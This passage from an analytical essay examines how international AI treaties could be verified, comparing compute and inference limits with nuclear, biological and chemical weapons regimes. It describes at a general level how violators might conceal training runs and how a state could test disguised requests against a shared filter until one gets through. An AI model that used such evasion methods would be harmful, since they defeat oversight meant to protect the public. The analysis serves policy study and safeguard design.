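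Developers can also hide a run by spreading it over many sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several of its own data centres, linked by fast connections. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 chips at a time in five countries. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is tiny by the standards of leading developers but about a seventeenth of the level at which the draft treaty's ban begins. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

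Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list other disguises, such as putting a data centre beside a power station that would explain the heat and electricity. They caution that measuring electricity use may catch only large violations.

Spreading a run across sites has drawbacks. Slow links waste some of the chips' time, and each extra site adds owners, technicians and electricity bills, any of which might expose the run. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest runs carried out over the internet were about a thousand times smaller than the leading developers' runs, but growing much faster. Distributed training is already close to being a problem for a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and will become one later for a ceiling near today's frontier. Inspectors who track every chip can partly avoid this problem by adding up chip-hours across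 sites and owners, without finding the run itself, though this is harder when the sites are in several countries.

### How much ability comes later

A limit on training alone works only if a model's abilities stay roughly where training left them. If "training" means pretraining, the evidence suggests they do not. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3 raised its success rate on a difficult American mathematics exam for school students from 15.6% to 71%. According to the company's later figures, all the post-training that led to its R1 model cost about $294,000 in chip time, around a twentieth of what it had spent on training V3.

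The post-training took something like 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of V3's computation. The draft treaty would have banned it, since its drafters evidently saw the problem and set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. But the run needed only about 147,000 chip-hours, which 200 chips can supply in a month, so it is hard to call it a large, visible event.

Pretraining computation has also become a poorer guide to a model's strength. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less total computation to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train the weaker GPT-4.5, released that February, because it put more effort into post-training. Scher and Thiergart treat pretraining computation as only a proxy for risk and accept that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference.

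A ceiling on total computation, including post-training, would deal with part of this, and would work better as post-training grows. In July 2025 xAI said that it had used roughly as much computation on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining, and a reinforcement learning run of that size is as conspicuous as a pretraining run of the same size.

Rules on training would not affect gains from inference. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, solved 74% of the problems in the same mathematics competition with one attempt at each. When it made 64 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer, it solved 83% but used 64 times as much computation. When a scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts, o1 solved 93%.

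In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported how seven models performed in simulated attacks on computer networks. Raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill. At $25 per million tokens, the larger allowance would cost at most $2,500 per attempt, a trivial sum for a government or a criminal gang.

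The best reply comes from the same tests. With the allowance fixed at 10 million tokens, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in one attack, and a model from February 2026 completed 9.8. This nearly sixfold improvement was far larger than the 59% gain from running a model for longer, and a freeze on new models would have prevented most of it. Some of the improvement probably came from post-training, however, so it is good evidence for limiting training as a whole but weaker evidence for limiting pretraining alone.

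The third step of the argument therefore still partly holds. Most of the growth in ability has come with new weights, and a ceiling that covers post-training would slow that growth. But the owners of exempted models could still get more out of them by running them longer, or by doing smaller rounds of post-training that monitors would struggle to detect. How much that matters depends on how close the models already are to a dangerous level. If a model completes 20 of the 32 steps when the ceiling takes effect, a 59% improvement would take it to the end.

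### Finding out in time

Monitors of a test ban always learn of a violation after it happens, because the explosion itself causes the tremor they detect. This delay has been tolerable. North Korea's first test, in 2006, showed other governments that the country had a working device, but it still had to produce material for more warheads. Those governments had years to apply pressure, although the pressure failed.

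Wasil and colleagues want forbidden training runs to be detected reliably and "early", meaning before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Daley says that monitors who find such a run when the finished model already exists in several copies have "information, not a warning". He wants checks during the run, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

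The IAEA has set itself deadlines of this kind, based on the conversion times described earlier. Its timeliness goals are to detect the diversion of enough material for a bomb within one month if the material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months if it is the same material in used fuel, and one year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium.

The corresponding time for a model is the length of the training run, which depends on the number of chips:

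days = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 8.64 × 10¹⁹)

| Size of the run | 390 chips | 11,600 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 30 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 100 days | 12 days |

An inspector who visits once a month would see a 100-day run at least three times. If her visits are evenly spaced but the violator cannot predict the dates, she has only about a 40% chance of arriving during a 12-day run. She would almost certainly miss a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on a large cluster. Monthly visits suit plutonium because a state needs at least a week or so to convert it for use in a weapon, however many people it employs. An AI developer can shorten a run by using more chips, as long as they are fast enough to work together.

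The training runs that are easiest to see are also the quickest. A violator with 100,000 chips cannot hide the building but may finish before anyone asks what is happening inside. Hiding the building is possible with 390 chips, but the violator then has to keep the run secret for a month. Inspectors would need permanent instruments for the large sites and an accurate list of chips for the small ones.

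Even after monitors detect a possible violation, they need time to confirm it, and governments need time to respond. Suppose monitors notice a suspicious 100-day run after 30 days and take another 20 to confirm it, and governments then argue for 30 days about what to do. That leaves 20 days to stop the run, and by then the latest unfinished versions of the model will be nearly as good as the final one. With 50,000 chips, the run would have ended after 23 days, before the monitors noticed anything.

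Late detection still has some value. Other governments would know that they faced a stronger model and could start repairing their software, or abandon the agreement and train their own. A state that expected to be discovered might decide not to cheat. But once the run has finished and the owner has copied the weights, it is too late to prevent the model's creation. The other parties can demand that the owner delete it, which they cannot verify, or try to limit how the owner uses it.

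## Limits on purpose and use: the biological and chemical weapons bans

When monitors find a forbidden model too late to prevent it, other states can still try to limit how its owner uses it. Some people think an AI agreement should limit use from the start. They argue that weights stay usable indefinitely and that most harm arises only when somebody runs a model. Running one on a large scale takes chips and electricity, which other governments can monitor. On this view, an agreement must cover inference as well as training.

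*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing law has the opposite emphasis. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither threshold counts inference, although a finished model can do more if its owner runs it for longer or connects it to tools and memory.

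Model weights can be stored indefinitely and, like a warhead in a silo, harm nobody while in storage. States nevertheless limit warheads because it is too late to act once one is in flight, so the stage at which harm occurs is not necessarily the stage at which it is easiest to prevent. A treaty with different rules for training and inference would also have to state which rule applies to reinforcement learning, in which a developer runs the model many times in order to train it.

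The claim about monitoring is partly right. Counting chips gives a rough estimate of how much inference a state can do, but reveals much less about what the inference is for.

Even if every premise held, the conclusion would follow only if the agreement left some model that was dangerous to run. A training cap that came early enough might leave none, but it is harder to argue that a cap could still come early enough now that Washington has restricted who may use Anthropic's Mythos 5. States that banned poison gas and germ weapons faced a similar difficulty, because the dangerous materials already existed and were often useful.

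### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. It does not restrict making or keeping them, and it provides for no inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% likewise have no oversight.

France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others attached reservations when they joined the Geneva Protocol. The ban would bind them only towards other members, and would lapse towards any enemy that broke it first or whose allies did. These conditions turned the ban into a promise not to use the weapons first. They also gave members a reason to keep gas, since a country without any could not retaliate in kind.

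The promise held best between enemies who could both retaliate. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun during the Second World War. In May 1942 Winston Churchill warned that Britain would drop gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Neither country used gas against the other, partly because they feared retaliation and partly because gas slows down an advancing army.

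The 1925 Geneva Protocol gave less protection to countries that could not retaliate. Italian aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, when both countries were parties to it. Iraq, also a party, used gas against Iran in the 1980s. In March 1984 a United Nations team confirmed that Iran had been attacked with mustard gas and tabun, but Iraq kept using gas until the war ended in 1988.

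The UN team could confirm that gas had been used without entering an Iraqi factory, because gas burns its victims and leaves residue in the soil. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* that the Protocol covered only the most observable use of these weapons. AI use is usually harder to observe. A power company can see that somebody has attacked its computers, but not necessarily whether a person or a model found the way in.

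Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. It has the same weakness, because a missile does the same damage whether or not anybody reviewed the target. Wan and colleagues describe an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 that killed 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. They cite a press investigation that found the likely cause was an AI targeting system using outdated data, which nobody could have learned from the wreckage.

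### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and banned development, production and stockpiling. Its drafters could not just set a ceiling in kilograms, because germs multiply. If a bacterium divides every half hour, one milligram becomes a kilogram after 20 doublings, or ten hours. In practice the process takes days, because the culture runs short of nutrients and workers have to move it to larger vessels in stages. A state that destroyed a tonne of anthrax but kept one vial would have given up very little.

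A vial of bacteria resembles a file of model weights, and a fermenter resembles the chips that run the model. If a fermenter yields 5 grams of bacteria per litre, producing a kilogram takes 200 litres of culture. Breweries and vaccine makers also use fermenters, so the drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention could not ban them.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention restricts germs and toxins according to their purpose. Members may never develop, produce or keep them "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Quantity matters only as evidence of purpose. A laboratory testing a vaccine might justify a few grams of anthrax, but not a tonne. The test also covers germs unknown in 1972, when the convention was signed, so members do not have to update a list.

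The weakness of a limit on purpose is that purpose can change without any visible change in the material. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, which had a lawful reason to hold anthrax. He died before prosecutors could charge him.

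The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto. In 2022 Russia complained about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat until 1992.

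The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, belonged to an enterprise that also made pesticides. According to Ken Alibek, who once ran it, the plant could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime campaign of less than a year. It needed to store very little in peacetime, so a limit on stocks would hardly have affected it. A state could similarly keep a large civilian data centre ready to run a dangerous model.

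Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw signs of weapons work, but their hosts offered innocent explanations. Inspectors can therefore struggle to prove a site's purpose even when they have access to it.

From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Daley lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the disputes that caused the talks to fail. The convention still has no standing verification system.

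### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines a weapon by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and quantities that fit that use. The same substance can therefore be legal for one use and illegal for another. For example, police may use tear gas for riot control, but the convention bans its use as a method of warfare.

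Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The drafters also sorted the most worrying chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

| List | Example | Ordinary use | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | A state may hold at most one tonne of all such chemicals together |
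| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, from which a state can make mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants declare production or use above one tonne a year, and inspectors may visit above ten |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit above 200 |

(The Schedule 2 figures are for thiodiglycol and most other ingredients on that list.)

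Inspectors can check a factory's stated purpose because permitted use consumes the chemical. Suppose an ink maker starts the year with 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol, buys 100 and ends with 12. If it says 100 tonnes went into ink, 8 tonnes are unexplained. Inspectors can also check the 100 tonnes, since each batch of ink needs a known amount of thiodiglycol. If sales records show only enough ink to have used 90 tonnes, the gap grows to 18 tonnes, enough in principle for about 23 tonnes of mustard gas.

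Consuming a chemical for permitted purposes thus explains where it went and leaves less of it for weapons. Running a model does neither. A hospital could use a model to produce a billion harmless answers and still have the same weights, which could then be used to answer a harmful question. An inspector who confirmed that all the answers were harmless still could not tell from them how the model might be used next.

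Thiodiglycol used to make ink cannot also be used to make mustard gas, and a chemist can tell the two products apart. The closest equivalent in AI inference is chip-hours, which compute accounting tracks. But a thousand tokens of legal advice take about as much computation as a thousand tokens of a phishing email, so nobody can tell from the accounts which was produced.

By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The system has worked less well when members lied. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine. They blamed the air force for a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

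Chlorine is on none of the convention's three lists, because countries need it to treat drinking water, but using it as a weapon is still forbidden. Inspectors could not realistically have tracked every cylinder in Syria, so they enforced that rule by investigating attacks afterwards, much as the UN team had done in Iran. General-purpose AI models look more like chlorine than sarin, because they also have wide civilian uses.

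Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory to look for secret sites. The host may cover sensitive equipment during the visit. No member has ever demanded such an inspection.

### Why only one ban got inspectors

Vaynman and Volpe explain such differences with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one. It depends on how the two look, how people make and deploy them, and how fast one converts into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need closer inspection to catch cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

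A technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated falls into what they call the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but cannot safely accept them. The upper rows of the table show how they code weapons, and the last three rows extend the scheme to AI.

| Technology | Distinguishable from civilian versions? | Integration (military / civilian) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
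| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | Low / low | Limits with several kinds of checks |
| Nuclear technology | No | Low / low | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical technology | No | Low / high | Ban with intrusive inspections |
| Biological technology since 1953 | No | Low / high | Ban without verification |
| Cyber weapons | No | High / high | No agreement |
| Model weights | No | High / high | None yet |
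| Data centres, under a rule on purpose | No | High / high | None yet |
| Data centres, under a rule on quantity | Does not matter | High / high | None yet |

Vaynman and Volpe's scheme explains why missiles were easier to limit than biological weapons, but not why the chemical and biological weapons bans differ. They give chemical and modern biological technology the same scores but put only biological technology in the dead zone. They keep chemical weapons out of it because those weapons have a narrow role in armed forces, but by their own account biological weapons do too.

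Other differences probably mattered more. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and making that much leaves traces in a factory's accounts, whereas growing a small biological culture does not. Chemical companies helped shape an inspection system they could accept, and according to Vaynman and Volpe, they pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. Timing also mattered. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, so the biological protocol came up for decision just as governments were losing interest in such agreements.

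Vaynman and Volpe place AI as a whole in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face insurmountable challenges. That seems right for weights, because the same file can serve a bank or an air force, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to tell which one was using it might learn how to copy it.

Data centres are a less hopeless case, because the difficulty of inspecting them depends on the rule. A rule on purpose would require inspectors to separate military from civilian work, though the machines look the same. A rule on quantity would avoid this, since a chip counts towards the ceiling whatever it is doing. That removes much of the detection problem but leaves the disclosure problem, which Daley also sees in limits on training. States have managed disclosure problems before by limiting where inspectors may go and what they may see.

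### What a rule on inference would have to observe

A rule that reaches inference need not be a test of purpose. The options differ greatly in how much an inspector has to see.

| Possible rule | What inspectors must establish | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on running capacity | How many chips exist and how many hours they work | Possible in rough form if inspectors can enter the buildings |
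| Only registered models may run | Which weights produced the answers | Suitable secure hardware exists, but the main services do not offer such proof to customers |
| Every request must pass an agreed filter | That the filter was switched on and unaltered | Companies run their own filters, and a rival state would have to trust them |
| No use for banned purposes | Who asked, why, and what they did with the answer | Companies check some customers, but nobody can check a state |

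The last rule is the true equivalent of Article I, but the text of a conversation is often not enough to apply it. A request to find flaws in software could come from its maker or from a thief. An attacker can also divide a job into innocent-looking parts and send them from different accounts or to different companies. Drafters could borrow the idea of types and quantities. A firm that declares it is testing its own software could justify a million searches for flaws in its own code, but not one search of a foreign electricity grid.

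Companies already have much of the necessary technology. Ansari's survey of twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference finds that fifteen rely on technology in commercial use. Providers count tokens, identify account holders, limit each customer's use, filter answers and suspend accounts. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, while Google keeps them for 60 days for certain powerful models.

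Most of these methods protect a company from its customers. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty as adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the model itself, none is adequate and seventeen are inadequate. Such a state controls the logs, the filters and the off-switch, so inspectors would have to rely on records kept by the state they were inspecting.

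The three methods with partial value against a state are usage quotas, cryptographic signatures and secure enclaves. Ansari's case for quotas is weak, because a state with its own data centre sets its own quotas. Signatures on a model's actions can show that nobody altered a record afterwards, but not that the action was lawful, and the suspect government may control the company that signs.

An enclave, a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement of which software it is running, is more promising. The statement could include the fingerprint of the weights, so an inspector could confirm that a machine was running a registered model without seeing the model or its conversations. Ansari thinks providers could offer this in two to three years. But this method doesn't cover undeclared machines, and a capable government might extract the signing key from its own hardware.

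Cryptographers can also prove that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the model or the question. For large models, these proofs take far too much computation to be practical.

The ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty methods for readiness and gave the same score on five, which is reasonable support for the readiness ratings. No second rater checked the ratings against different kinds of attackers.

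Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about what governments could build. They think states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation, including rules on deployment, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Their scheme would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and create another data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. That site could examine records of the work and report only whether the work followed the rules, somewhat like the green or red light proposed for warheads. They expect much less progress on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where governments guard their secrets most closely.

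### Privacy, secrets and general use

Ansari compares checking individual questions to surveillance of communications, which is more intrusive than financial reporting. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and employers, and companies paste in contracts and unpublished research. A government might allow its own companies to scan these conversations for abuse but still refuse to let a rival's inspectors read a sample.

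Automatic filters would reduce the reading but not eliminate it. The developer's cluster described earlier could produce about 10¹² tokens a day, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens. Suppose one answer in a million serves a banned purpose, and a filter catches all of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would flag about 1,000 real cases and a million false ones. A second filter with the same error rate would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's. Similar filters tend to make similar mistakes.

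A shared filter also raises a problem that chemical inspectors do not have. Both governments would need to examine it before they trusted it with their data, but a government that knows exactly how the filter works can test disguised requests against its own copy until one gets through.

Daley proposes that monitoring channels separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. This would make inspections easier to accept, but he calls it conjecture that anyone could guarantee such separation against a hostile state. Even if his proposal works, Dodge and Hochberg's objection from general use remains, because privacy technology can't determine where research ends and preparation for an attack begins.

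The chemical lists suggest a partial answer. Negotiators could limit the treaty to a short list of tasks with almost no peaceful use, such as giving instructions for making a known pathogen spread more easily. The treaty would require each country to pass laws making companies block these tasks and report attempts. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to make violations a crime for their own citizens. Defensive laboratories would need exceptions, which can fail, as the anthrax letters showed.

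Ansari thinks arms control is a less useful guide to this kind of work than the rules against money laundering, which require banks in more than 200 countries and territories to identify customers and report suspicious payments. The comparison suits commercial AI services well but is less helpful between rival governments, since banks mainly report on their customers and not on the state that licenses them. Open-weight models are like cash, because there is no intermediary to report on someone who runs one privately.

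Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should manage behaviour when they can't limit a technology. States would watch for the effects of an action, which is roughly how the Geneva Protocol worked. They could agree not to attack one another's hospitals or power grids by computer, with or without AI. Governments could investigate a breach from the victim's side, without inspecting anybody's conversations. But they could act only after the damage was done and they had identified the attacker. That might be tolerable for a power cut that engineers can repair within a day, but not for an engineered disease that is already spreading.
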